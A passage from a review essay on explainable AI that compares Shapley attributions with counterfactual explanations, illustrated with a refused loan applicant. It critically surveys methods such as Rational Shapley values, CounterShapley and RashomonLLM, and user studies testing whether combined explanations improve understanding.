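The proof starts from a sparse counterfactual and restores the person's own values one at a time. The first restoration already reverses the decision, so it gets all the credit. Each of the c changed features comes first in the same number of orders, so each scores 1/c, as in the count. The result also holds for other ways of dividing credit that treat such features equally, including the Banzhaf value, a measure of voting power.

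Profiles A and B are both sparse. Income gets all the credit in A and splits it equally with savings in B, so both methods give income 0.75 and savings 0.25. When applied to the score, SHAP attributes only 64 percent of the shortfall to income. The equivalence therefore does not extend to ordinary SHAP scores, even with the same counterfactuals as the baseline.

The agreement between counting and Counterfactual SHAP depends mainly on the sparsity condition. In the paper's example, six features equal 1, and the decision is yes if x₁ is present along with either x₂ or both x₃ and x₄. The counterfactual sets the first five features to 0, although changing x₁ alone would reverse the decision. Counting the changed features gives each of the five a score of 1/5, including x₅, which the model ignores. Counterfactual SHAP gives x₁ through x₅ scores of 7/12, 3/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 0.

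Removing unnecessary changes from the counterfactual makes the two methods agree, but it also removes this detail. Setting x₁ alone to 0 reverses the decision, so one trimmed version gives x₁ all the credit. Another changes x₂ and x₃, which get half each, and leaves x₁ with nothing. (The paper lists x₁ with x₂, and x₁ with x₃ and x₄, as the trimmed versions, but these are the combinations that preserve the decision, and they do not fit its own definition.)

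In experiments on three datasets, trimming the counterfactuals changed the feature rankings based on counts much more than those based on SHAP. The rank correlation before and after trimming was 0.03 to 0.77 for counts and 0.43 to 0.84 for SHAP. Albini and colleagues warn against counting changes in untrimmed counterfactuals, because the count can include changes to features that the model does not use.

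### Comparison cases that suit the user

Counterfactual SHAP takes its comparison cases from a search. Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, instead bases them on what the person asking wants and believes. She specifies the outcome she had hoped for, the features she wants to hold fixed, and how the other features may vary. Cases that meet these conditions form what Watson calls a relevant subspace. She also states how much she values each combination of action and outcome, and how likely she thinks each outcome is in light of a given explanation. The method then works as follows:

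1. Propose several groups of comparison cases.
2. Calculate Shapley scores against each group, skipping any that are empty.
3. For each set of scores, update her beliefs and find the action with the highest expected value to her.
4. Return the set of scores whose best action has the highest expected value.

People who cannot put numbers on their preferences can rank the explanations informally.

Watson illustrates this with two patients, Bert and Ernie, who have identical medical data and the same high predicted risk from diabetes. Bert would hate to give up carbohydrates, and Ernie would hate to give up fat. A low-fat diet is slightly better for losing weight, while a low-carbohydrate diet also lowers blood pressure. Body mass index scores 95 and blood pressure 29 in Bert's explanation, compared with 43 and 67 in Ernie's. The two explanations do not contradict each other, because they use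 different comparison groups. Similarly, if the refused applicant would rather earn more, she could use profile A, where income is the only reason. If she would rather save, she could use profile B, where savings come first.

A credit example shows what the method adds to ordinary SHAP. Ruth, an applicant, has a predicted chance of success of 0.73, just below the threshold of 0.74 but above the average of 0.70. Ordinary SHAP would explain why she did slightly better than average, which doesn't explain a refusal. Watson compares her with successful applicants who have similar demographic characteristics. Her loan is about twice as long as theirs on average, and its duration scores −0.115. The loan amount scores +0.061, even though it is above the group's average. Watson concludes that a shorter loan could get her approved. That is plausible, but her age counts against her more, at −0.168,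 and the scores don't establish that a shorter loan would be enough. Running the model once with a shorter loan would show whether it is.

Watson also gives a uniqueness theorem. Rational Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy the classical Shapley axioms and a new one, rationality, which requires the comparison group to give the user the highest expected reward. Watson argues in the proof that if another group gave a higher reward, the first group could not have been relevant. But Watson defines relevance only by the outcome, the fixed features and the allowed variation, not by the reward. The theorem is better read as a claim that the Shapley formula is unique once someone has chosen the best group.

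The reward is also a doubtful way to choose evidence. In another example, a young Black defendant with a high score from a model that imitates COMPAS is deciding whether to sue its makers. Suing is worth 5 to him if the model is biased and −1 if it isn't, and doing nothing is worth 0. If he thinks bias is 50 percent likely, suing has an expected value of 2. That value rises to 3.8 if one comparison group raises his estimate to 80 percent, and falls to 1.4 if another lowers it to 40 percent. The method would choose the first group because it makes suing look better, whether or not it is better evidence of bias. Watson prefers the rational scores in this example because they lead to a higher expected reward.

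Watson anticipates the charge of confirmation bias. He replies that a group may be empty, that small groups give unstable scores which a proper statistical test would catch, and that stating the chosen group openly makes manipulation harder. Only the third reply helps against a large group that someone picked for its result. It helps more if the user has to name the group before seeing any scores, but step 4 compares the groups only after calculating their scores.

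Watson's method needs a separate Shapley calculation for every candidate group, and eliciting preferences and beliefs probably takes more effort than the calculations. Albini and colleagues (2021) object that the method gives little guidance on how to choose the groups or turn the scores into actions. Watson deliberately leaves the choice of groups open because it depends on the context.

### Scores for the changes in one counterfactual

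Sometimes the lender already has a counterfactual and wants to show how much each of its changes contributes. *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens, 2023) proposes CounterShapley values, which use the Shapley calculation to divide the difference in score between the counterfactual and the original profile among the changes. For profile B, the extra savings contribute 0.10 and the extra income 0.04.

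These are the scores from the table with their signs reversed. SHAP always gives the CounterShapley values with opposite signs when its only baseline is a single counterfactual, and counterfactual SHAP averages them over a set of counterfactuals. SHAP can therefore compare two individual cases if one of them is the baseline. Meulemeester and colleagues write that it cannot, which is true only of its usual baseline.

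Calculating the contribution of each change in a counterfactual with K changes takes 2ᴷ runs of the model, or 16 for four changes. KernelSHAP needs up to 2ᴹ runs for each background case, where M is the total number of features. For counterfactuals with many changes, the paper offers a greedy method that at each step makes the remaining change that raises the model's score most. This takes only about K² runs, but it measures each change's contribution in only one order. In an example with four changes, the greedy method first switched the applicant's sex from male to female, which raised the score only a little. It raised the salary later, which had the largest effect. Over all orders, sex accounted for 40.6 percent of the rise and salary for 23.2 percent, because the change of sex made the later changes more effective.

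Running the model on every combination of changes can also reveal faults in the counterfactual. In one counterfactual that DiCE produced for the Adult-Income data, the change of occupation was unnecessary. In a wine-quality example, one change had a negative value because it lowered the score on average, but the decision would not have switched without it, so making only the changes with positive values would have failed.

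The main drawback is that features the counterfactual does not change get no score. The refused applicant would learn from profile B that savings contribute more than income, but would learn nothing about her credit history. In a test with three informative features and three random ones, the random features had non-zero CounterShapley values in 3 to 7 percent of explanations, while LIME and SHAP gave them non-zero scores every time. This difference is mostly due to a counterfactual search that changes few features, so it is less of an advantage than it appears.

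The scores also depend on how the method divides the effect of changes that interact. In *Aumann-SHAP*, Belahcen and Mussard (2026) object that the Shapley calculation always splits such effects equally. Their method cuts each change into small steps, treats every step as a player, and adds up the credit for each feature's steps. With one step per feature, it gives the ordinary Shapley result, and as the steps get smaller, it approaches Integrated Gradients. For the function x₁²x₂ and a move from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the ordinary calculation gives each feature 1/2, while very small steps give x₁ 2/3 and x₂ 1/3.

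On German Credit, the finer division changed the ranking of features in 12.3 percent of cases. On a heart disease dataset, it gave cholesterol a negative contribution where the equal split gave a positive one. Belahcen and Mussard call this correcting a sign error, but that assumes the features should change gradually and together. An applicant who gets a raise on one day and then saves for a year does not change that way. As with min(x₁, x₂), both divisions are correct calculations, so specifying the counterfactual does not fully determine the scores.

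### Two explanations shown as a pair

Keeping the explanations separate avoids merging their numbers. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) observe that people read things into an explanation that it does not contain. For example, lay people often infer from a counterfactual how important each feature was. A disclaimer could warn them, but it cannot list everything an explanation omits. Xuan and colleagues propose adding a second explanation that covers what people are most likely to infer wrongly from the first.

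Their framework begins with what each type of explanation conveys and what it leaves open. The table gives six of their ten types.

| Explanation | Conveys | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How much each feature contributed to one prediction | Interactions between features; importance across all predictions |
| Counterfactual | Changes that would alter one prediction | How those changes would affect other predictions |
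| Global feature importance | Which features matter overall | Importance in a single case; interactions |
| Decision rules or trees | Roughly how the model behaves overall | How well the rules match the model; relationships between features |
| Data analysis | Which values are common or unusual | How those values affect predictions |
| Nearest neighbours | The most similar training cases | Patterns across the whole model |

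The designer then judges candidates for the second explanation by four criteria. It should add information (novelty), may be broader or more detailed than the first (granularity), should not repeat it (non-redundancy), and should share enough context for people to connect the two (coherency). According to Xuan and colleagues, a counterfactual and a set of decision rules overlap too much because both describe which feature values lead to which outcomes. A counterfactual and global feature importance have too little in common, but a counterfactual and a local feature attribution make a good pair.

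Three measures are meant to put numbers on this. Information richness, H(X), is the amount of intelligible information in explanation X. Mutual information, I(X; Y), is the amount that X and Y share, and should be low but not zero. Information gain is what Y adds to X:

information gain = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

If a counterfactual had a richness of 3 and shared 1 unit with an attribution, it would add 2. But the paper gives no formula for richness or overlap. It suggests using the number of features or the length of the explanation, and reports no values for any pair. The names come from information theory, where they have exact probabilistic definitions, but here they are closer to a checklist, so two designers could easily score the same pair differently.

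The paper's example is a patient with a high predicted risk of a heart attack. The attribution ranks cholesterol first, so the patient might think lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. The counterfactual corrects that impression by showing that lower blood pressure and more exercise would reduce the predicted risk. But from the counterfactual alone, the patient might think blood pressure and exercise were the main causes of the high risk. The attribution corrects that by showing how much each feature contributed. However, the paper's table does not list each feature's contribution among the things a counterfactual leaves open.

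The refused applicant could get a similar pair: profile A and her SHAP scores against the average applicant. The lender would need to label them carefully, because the scores account for a gap of 0.23 points, while the profile closes a gap of 0.14. Using profile A as SHAP's baseline would remove the mismatch, but the attribution would then go entirely to income and add very little to the counterfactual. The choice of baseline therefore affects both novelty and coherency, although it is not mentioned in the framework.

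An attribution paired with a counterfactual explains both why the model's output differs from the baseline and what would change the decision. Computing the pair takes as much work as computing its two parts. The pair preserves both explanations but doesn't give a single answer, so the reader has to combine them. Xuan and colleagues propose the framework without testing it on users, and they acknowledge that a complicated pair could increase users' mental effort and affect their trust.

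### Sets of explanations written by a language model

A lender could also generate many explanations and report what most of them agree on. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, does this with RashomonLLM, named after the Rashomon set, the set of models that predict almost equally well. It uses a large language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, in three roles:

1. An explainer reads records with known outcomes, with a random 20 percent of the features hidden, and writes rules. A rule might be that a high balance makes bank customers more likely to leave if they joined recently.
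2. A predictor uses the rules to predict outcomes.
3. A reviewer looks at a sample of the errors and revises the explanation and the instructions for the explainer.

The cycle repeats until the errors level off. Li runs it from several differently worded starting prompts, breaks the resulting explanations into individual claims, and keeps those that appear in more than half of the explanations.

RashomonLLM mainly explains the data. Li defines fidelity as closeness to the true relationships between features and outcomes, and wants the set to describe the population the records come from. Each run also explains its own predictor, which is instructed to follow the rules, but not the model that refused the applicant. If the lender's model wrongly penalised her address, RashomonLLM could correctly find that address has no bearing on repayment, and she would still not know why she was refused.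 The lender could give RashomonLLM its model's decisions instead of repayment records, but it would then have to check the rules against that model.

Li trained five kinds of model on credit scores simulated from a known linear formula and explained them with SHAP. For two of the models, SHAP reversed the order of the two least important features. Li takes this as a sign that no single explanation is valid, but each explanation may have been accurate about its own model.

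The explanations improve prediction. On the simulated credit scores, GPT-4o's typical error was 5.97 points without an explanation, 3.36 with an explanation containing 10 percent noise, and 0.81 with the correct explanation. Li also reports better accuracy than competing methods in predicting which bank customers leave, how long transplant patients survive, and which live streams people click on.

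The method's guarantees are weaker than they look. Li proves that the method can recover every explanation in the set, but the proof assumes that the method's runs can get arbitrarily close to each one, which is nearly the same claim. Li also argues that errors shrink when many independent explanations agree, but these explanations all come from the same language model and data, so they may share mistakes. A majority vote can also combine claims that never appeared together in any one explanation. The method also uses a lot of compute, because each cycle sends the training data through a language model in batches of about 100,000 tokens.

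### Whether merging produces an ideal explainer

Rational Shapley values come closest to a method that could serve every purpose, since they adapt to the user, the contrast and the features the user wants to hold fixed. But Watson holds that how appropriate an explanation is depends on who wants it and why. He rejects both the idea of a single ideal explanation and the view that all explanations are equally valid.

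His method supports that position. Once every setting is fixed, it gives one answer, but the settings determine which question it answers. In the table of the refused applicant's scores, every row uses the same model, applicant and formula, and only the comparison cases differ. The user must also decide whether to explain the score or the decision, a choice that moved income's share from 64 to 75 percent, and how to divide the credit when changes interact. One formula for many questions is still useful, because users have to state choices that ordinary software makes by default.

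Even with well-chosen settings, one list of scores cannot both explain why the refused applicant is below average and summarize profiles A and B, because her credit history must score −0.18 in the explanation and 0 in the summary. She needs two lists, or a list of reasons together with the approved profiles. A lender that uses counterfactual SHAP has already found those profiles, so it could include them in the letter without further computation.

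## Whether people understand more from several explanations

A lender can easily add approved profiles to a letter of reasons, but the applicant has to read both and work out how they fit together. Some experiments test whether people learn from explanations by asking them to predict what a model will do. Others measure how well people decide with a model's help, or ask how satisfied they are with an explanation. Results often differ between these measures, because people can like an explanation without learning much from it.

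### What people infer from one explanation

The main reason to pair explanations is that people draw conclusions a single explanation does not support. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested how often this happens among 200 people in the UK, 79 percent of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The model rated a person's risk of a disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index. Each participant saw a counterfactual, a bar chart of each feature's overall importance, a plot of how one person's prediction changes as two features vary, and the model itself, which was either a logistic regression or a decision tree. Each explanation concerned a different disease and a different person, so participants could not use one to interpret another.

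For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation showed whether one statement was true but not whether the other was, so the right answer to the second was "cannot infer". For example, when a counterfactual changed glucose and body mass index, the second statement was that these two features had influenced the person's result most. The approximate figures in the table are calculated from the coefficients of the paper's regression.

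| Explanation | Right about the settled statement | Right about the open statement |
|---|---|---|
| Plot of two features | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

Participants understood the plot and the importance chart best, but they also drew the most unsupported conclusions from them. Many thought they could tell from the importance chart whether raising body mass index and insulin would raise the risk, although it showed only how much each feature mattered, not in which direction. Those who made this kind of mistake with the chart were more confident than those who noticed that the information was missing.

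Xuan and colleagues proposed pairing explanations as a remedy but did not test any pairs. The idea later developed into the framework for complementary pairs.

The scores for open statements are hard to interpret, however. Participants chose "cannot infer" for less than a quarter of all statements, although it was right for half of them, so they may have been reluctant to choose it. Confusion may also have raised the counterfactual's score on open statements, because people who don't follow an explanation may well answer "cannot infer." The counterfactual's 53 percent on settled statements is close to what someone would get by picking true or false at random.

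### Four methods at once

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested a combination directly. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted income from the Adult-Income data. The students saw explanations from one of four methods or from all four together, which the paper calls the Composite:

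- LIME.
- Anchor, which finds a rule that makes the same prediction very likely whenever it applies.
- Prototype, which shows a similar known case and the features that matter for the similarity.
- Decision Boundary, a counterfactual method that shows a few edits that reverse the prediction.

The students predicted the model's outputs before and after seeing explanations, and the change in their accuracy measured how much they had learned. In the forward test, they studied 16 explained examples and predicted outputs for new inputs from memory. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input with its prediction and explanation, and predicted what the model would do with an altered version. The model was wrong in half of the original cases, so students could not succeed by working out the true answer. The table shows the changes in accuracy in percentage points.

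| | Accuracy before | LIME | Anchor | Prototype | Decision Boundary | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income data, both tests | 70.74 | +11.25 | +5.01 | +1.68 | +5.27 | +0.33 |
| Film reviews, both tests | 62.67 | +0.99 | +1.71 | +3.68 | −1.93 | +3.80 |
| Forward test, both datasets | 69.71 | +5.70 | +0.86 | −2.64 | −0.92 | −2.07 |
| Counterfactual test, both datasets | 63.13 | +5.25 | +5.66 | +9.53 | +2.48 | +7.36 |

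On the income data, LIME alone brought a significant gain (p = .014), while the Composite, which included LIME, brought almost no gain (p = .952). The Composite's gain of 7.36 points in the counterfactual test could also be due to chance (p = .122). Yet students rated the Composite among the best methods, at 5.10 out of 7 on the income data, just behind LIME at 5.36. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students who rated an explanation more highly were more likely to predict the model's output correctly.

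These results are too little evidence to conclude that adding three methods cancelled LIME's benefit. The 39 completed tests were spread over ten combinations of method and dataset, so each had only a handful of people. The margin of error was about 10 points for the Composite and 9 for LIME, or roughly 14 for the difference between them, which was only 10.9 points. LIME's benefit is itself uncertain, because it was the only significant result in ten comparisons and would not remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

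The forward test shows one way a combination could fail. Students in the Composite group had to remember four explanations for each of 16 examples, and some participants in the study said they found it hard to retain what they had learned. The Composite did better in the counterfactual test, where the explanations stayed in view, though this difference is also within the margin of error.

A combination of explanations can also fail because none of them covers the question. In one item, the model rated a review as positive, and students had to predict the model's output after several words were changed, including "bittersweet" to "teary". Anchor's rule applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet". LIME gave tiny weights to all the words it listed, and Prototype identified no important words. Decision Boundary's example replaced two of the same words, but with different substitutes, so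 it was hard to tell whether the example resembled the altered review. The altered review was negative, but only 7 of 13 responses were right after students saw the explanations.

### A combination that scored below no explanation

*Alterfactual Explanations* (Mertes, Karle and colleagues, 2022) reported the most discouraging result for combining explanations. An alterfactual explanation changes irrelevant features as much as possible without changing the decision. If a lender ignores skin colour, for example, the explanation could show that an applicant would have received the same answer with any other skin colour.

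The experiment tested 113 online participants with an imaginary AI that detected forged historical documents. The AI classified a document as forged if it had 50 words or fewer, or if it had 51 to 150 words and the parchment was not dark. The year of creation did not affect its decisions. Participants saw counterfactuals, alterfactuals, both or neither. They predicted the AI's decision for eight documents and then rated how relevant each feature was.

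People who saw only alterfactuals judged the relevance of the features significantly better than every other group. People who saw two kinds of explanation scored lowest, below those who saw none. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the model's decisions, and the three groups with explanations were about equally satisfied. Mertes and colleagues suggest that two explanations overwhelmed people, but they did not measure mental effort.

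The comparison with no explanation is much weaker than it sounds. Participants had to click a button to see an explanation, and the researchers moved anyone who never did so to the no-explanation group. The groups were therefore no longer random, because people who ignored explanations were all in one group. The paper's test statistics imply that this left about 11 people in the combined group, 15 with alterfactuals, 19 with counterfactuals and 68 with no explanation. They also imply that the combined group scored about 0.4 standard deviations below the no-explanation group. The paper reports no test of this difference, which is too small to be significant with groups of this size. The combined group did score significantly below the alterfactual group (p = .002), so there is better evidence that adding counterfactuals removed the benefit of alterfactuals.

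The two explanations may also have seemed to conflict. For one 40-word document on dark parchment, the alterfactual changed the parchment to light, and the document was still a forgery. The counterfactual kept the parchment dark and raised the word count to 51, which made the document authentic. But colour matters at 51 words, since a light document of that length would be a forgery. A participant with both explanations had to realise that changing the parchment colour would alter the result for the changed document but not for the original. An attribution and a counterfactual can cause the same difficulty, because a feature that scores zero for a person may start to matter once she changes something else.

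### Explanations in sequence

More explanations did help in a study by Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020), in *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*. They asked 30 data science practitioners and students to audit a model that predicted acute kidney injury in patients hospitalised with COVID-19. The participants judged whether its prediction was right for each of 12 patients. It was wrong for six of them. For each patient, they answered three times as the evidence grew:

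1. They saw a Break-down explanation, which is a feature attribution.
2. They also saw a curve of how the prediction would change if the most important feature changed and the others stayed the same.
3. They also saw Shapley values and a curve for another feature.

The curves serve as single-feature counterfactuals, because a reader can see where the prediction crosses the threshold. Accuracy rose from 52.2 percent with the first attribution to 65.8 percent with the full set, and the share of definite answers rose from 23.1 to 35.3 percent. The share of "I don't know" answers fell from 12.8 to 5.2 percent. All three changes were statistically significant.

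The study's design favoured the full set of explanations in two ways. Everyone saw the explanations in the same order, and no control group judged the same patient three times with only the first attribution, so some of the improvement could have come from taking a second and third look. Baniecki and colleagues had also asked three experts to judge 24 patients using all the explanations, and kept the 12 on which the experts agreed most, which selected patients for whom the full set gave a clear picture. Even so, average accuracy fell at one step for two of the 12 patients. Of the 21 participants who described drawbacks of seeing more explanations, 15 mentioned the mental load.

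If load is the problem, presenting the same explanations one at a time might help. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Explaining AI Without Code* with DashAI, a program for building models without writing code. Ten novices and ten experts worked with KernelSHAP and two global explanations, one ranking features by importance and the other showing how the average prediction varies with one feature. Half generated and analysed the explanations one at a time, and the other half did so all at once. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.38).

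With ten people in each group, the study could have detected only a very large difference. It measured satisfaction and whether participants could complete tasks in the program, such as comparing the three explanations, which 90 percent managed. It did not test whether they could predict the model's behavior better. Since everyone saw all three explanations, the results are about how to present explanations and cannot show whether three are better than one.

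### Recent comparisons of single explanations

Two larger experiments compared attributions with counterfactuals without combining them. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 online participants estimated house prices with the help of a model. Each participant received SHAP scores, point counterfactuals, interval counterfactuals or no explanation. A point counterfactual describes one changed version of the house for which the model would predict a price €50,000 lower. An interval counterfactual gives a range of values for each feature, so it covers many such houses.

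In the first part, participants saw the model's prediction and estimated the true price. Only people with interval counterfactuals did significantly better than those with no explanation. The paper concludes that intervals are better than the other explanations, but the differences among the three kinds of explanation were not significant.

The paper also treats a smaller error in this task as a sign of better understanding. But participants could see the model's prediction, so they could reduce their error by staying closer to it, without understanding the model. This may have happened, because people in the interval group later chose to leave the estimate to the model more often than people with no explanation. The second part, in which participants predicted the model's output for new houses without seeing an explanation first, was a better test of understanding. No group did significantly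 better than any other.

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 participants acted as lenders and, after a practice round, decided whether to approve eight loan applications. Some had no AI assistance, and some saw only the AI's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. The others also saw similar past cases, SHAP scores, a rule, or three counterfactuals from DiCE. The AI was wrong about three of the eight.

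Both SHAP (p = .035) and counterfactuals (p = .015) were associated with more accurate decisions than no assistance, but neither met the study's stricter threshold of .01. A follow-up analysis suggested that counterfactuals helped mainly when the AI was wrong. They raised the log-odds of an accurate decision by 0.87 when the prediction was wrong, but by only 0.03 (0.87 − 0.84) when it was correct. Reliance on correct predictions can therefore hardly have changed, because agreeing with a correct prediction is the same as making an accurate decision, yet Cau and Spano emphasise that counterfactuals increased it.

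Participants found the counterfactuals harder to understand than the SHAP scores, even though the two had similar effects on accuracy. Cau and Spano recommend combining several kinds of explanation so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. Their experiment shows that such weaknesses exist, but no group received a combination of explanations, so it did not test whether combining them helps.

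### Satisfaction without better predictions

People can also be more satisfied with counterfactuals even when they learn no more from them than from a simpler explanation. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) asked 127 volunteers to predict the answers of an imaginary app that judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. During training, participants guessed the app's answer and then saw the correct one with an explanation. One group saw counterfactuals, such as "John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of five." Another saw causal explanations, such as "John was over the limit because he drank five units." A third saw only a description of the result. All participants then predicted the app's answers for new people without explanations.

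People trained with counterfactuals predicted more accurately than those given only descriptions, but no more accurately than those given causal explanations. They were still more satisfied with their explanations and trusted them more. The causal explanations resemble a single-feature attribution, since they give the cause but not how much change would have been enough to alter the outcome.

Warren and colleagues also found that people understood explanations about categories, such as whether the drinker had a full stomach, better than explanations about quantities, such as body weight. Many loan features are quantities, so a letter may be harder to learn from if the lender asks for an income of 0.88 than if it asks for a guarantor.

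A lender that chose its letter by surveying customers could therefore choose the wrong one. Customers might prefer the letter with the most explanations, as Hase and Bansal's students liked the Composite, or the one that seems easiest to understand. In the study by Xuan and colleagues, people were most likely to overinterpret the importance chart and the plot of two features, which they also found easiest to understand.

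### Why the results differ

The experiments set different tasks, some of which need only one kind of explanation. To predict how a model responds to a small change, a person mainly needs its local slope, which LIME estimates. This fits LIME's strong result on the income data and the 2022 experiment by Chen, Johnson and colleagues, in which people with LIME scores predicted the direction of a change far better than people with SHAP scores. Adding a prototype or a rule gives such a person more to read but may not help. A second explanation is more useful to an auditor looking for wrong predictions, because a suspicious curve can reveal a problem that an attribution does not show. Baniecki and colleagues tested this task and found a benefit.

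Expertise may matter too. The people who gained from a sequence of explanations worked in or studied data science, while those who did poorly with a combination were online workers judging documents. But the studies differed in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence. Evidence from within single studies is mixed. In the experiment by Xuan and colleagues, more educated participants scored higher on what explanations showed and on what they left open. In the DashAI study, novices rated the explanations somewhat higher than experts did, but the difference was not significant (p = .082). Cau and Spano expected people who enjoy demanding mental work to make better use of explanations, but found no difference in accuracy or in how hard the task felt.

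Overload is the most common reason given for poor results. It is plausible, but none of the experiments with a combined group measured it separately from other causes. A person may do badly because there is too much to read, because the explanations seem to conflict, or because she has to remember them. These causes need different remedies. Shorter explanations would reduce the reading, and keeping them on the page would mean she doesn't have to remember them. Conflicts require a label that states what each explanation compares the person with.

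A single kind of explanation may also give people more information. Interval counterfactuals do this by replacing single values with ranges. Xuan and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Bove and colleagues in which showing several counterfactuals improved both understanding and satisfaction. In both cases, the reader has to learn only one format.

### Participants are not refused applicants

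None of these experiments tests whether people understand more from a local attribution and a counterfactual together than from either alone. The Composite also included two other methods, alterfactuals are not attributions, and the kidney study had no group that saw only the curves.

The participants also had different aims from a refused applicant, who has to decide what to do about her own refusal. They predicted outputs, estimated prices, checked a model for mistakes or decided on other people's loans. An applicant may know that she could raise her savings but not her income, or that the lender has recorded a missed payment by mistake. None of the participants had private knowledge of this kind about the cases they judged. Some participants also learned from dozens of examples, whereas an applicant gets one letter. But she has more reason to read it carefully and can take days to do so,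 which may make overload less of a problem for her than for someone completing an online study in 15 minutes.

To test a letter for recourse, researchers would have to measure whether people choose a feasible change that would lead to approval. They would also have to include applicants with fixed predictions, to see whether people recognize that no change will help, and test whether people can spot an error or a reason to complain. Predicting the model more accurately would not guarantee any of these abilities. For example, an applicant could correctly predict that an income of 0.88 leads to approval and still spend the savings she will need if her income reaches only 0.68.

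Such an experiment would need far more people than the existing tests of combinations had. Suppose that 60 percent of applicants with only a counterfactual would choose a plan that works, and that adding an attribution would raise this to 70 percent. If each person makes one choice, researchers would need about 350 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With three groups, one given an attribution, one a counterfactual and one both, they would need more than 1,000 people in total. This would show only what people plan to do. To find out whether the letter helps people get loans, researchers would have to follow real applicants until they apply again.
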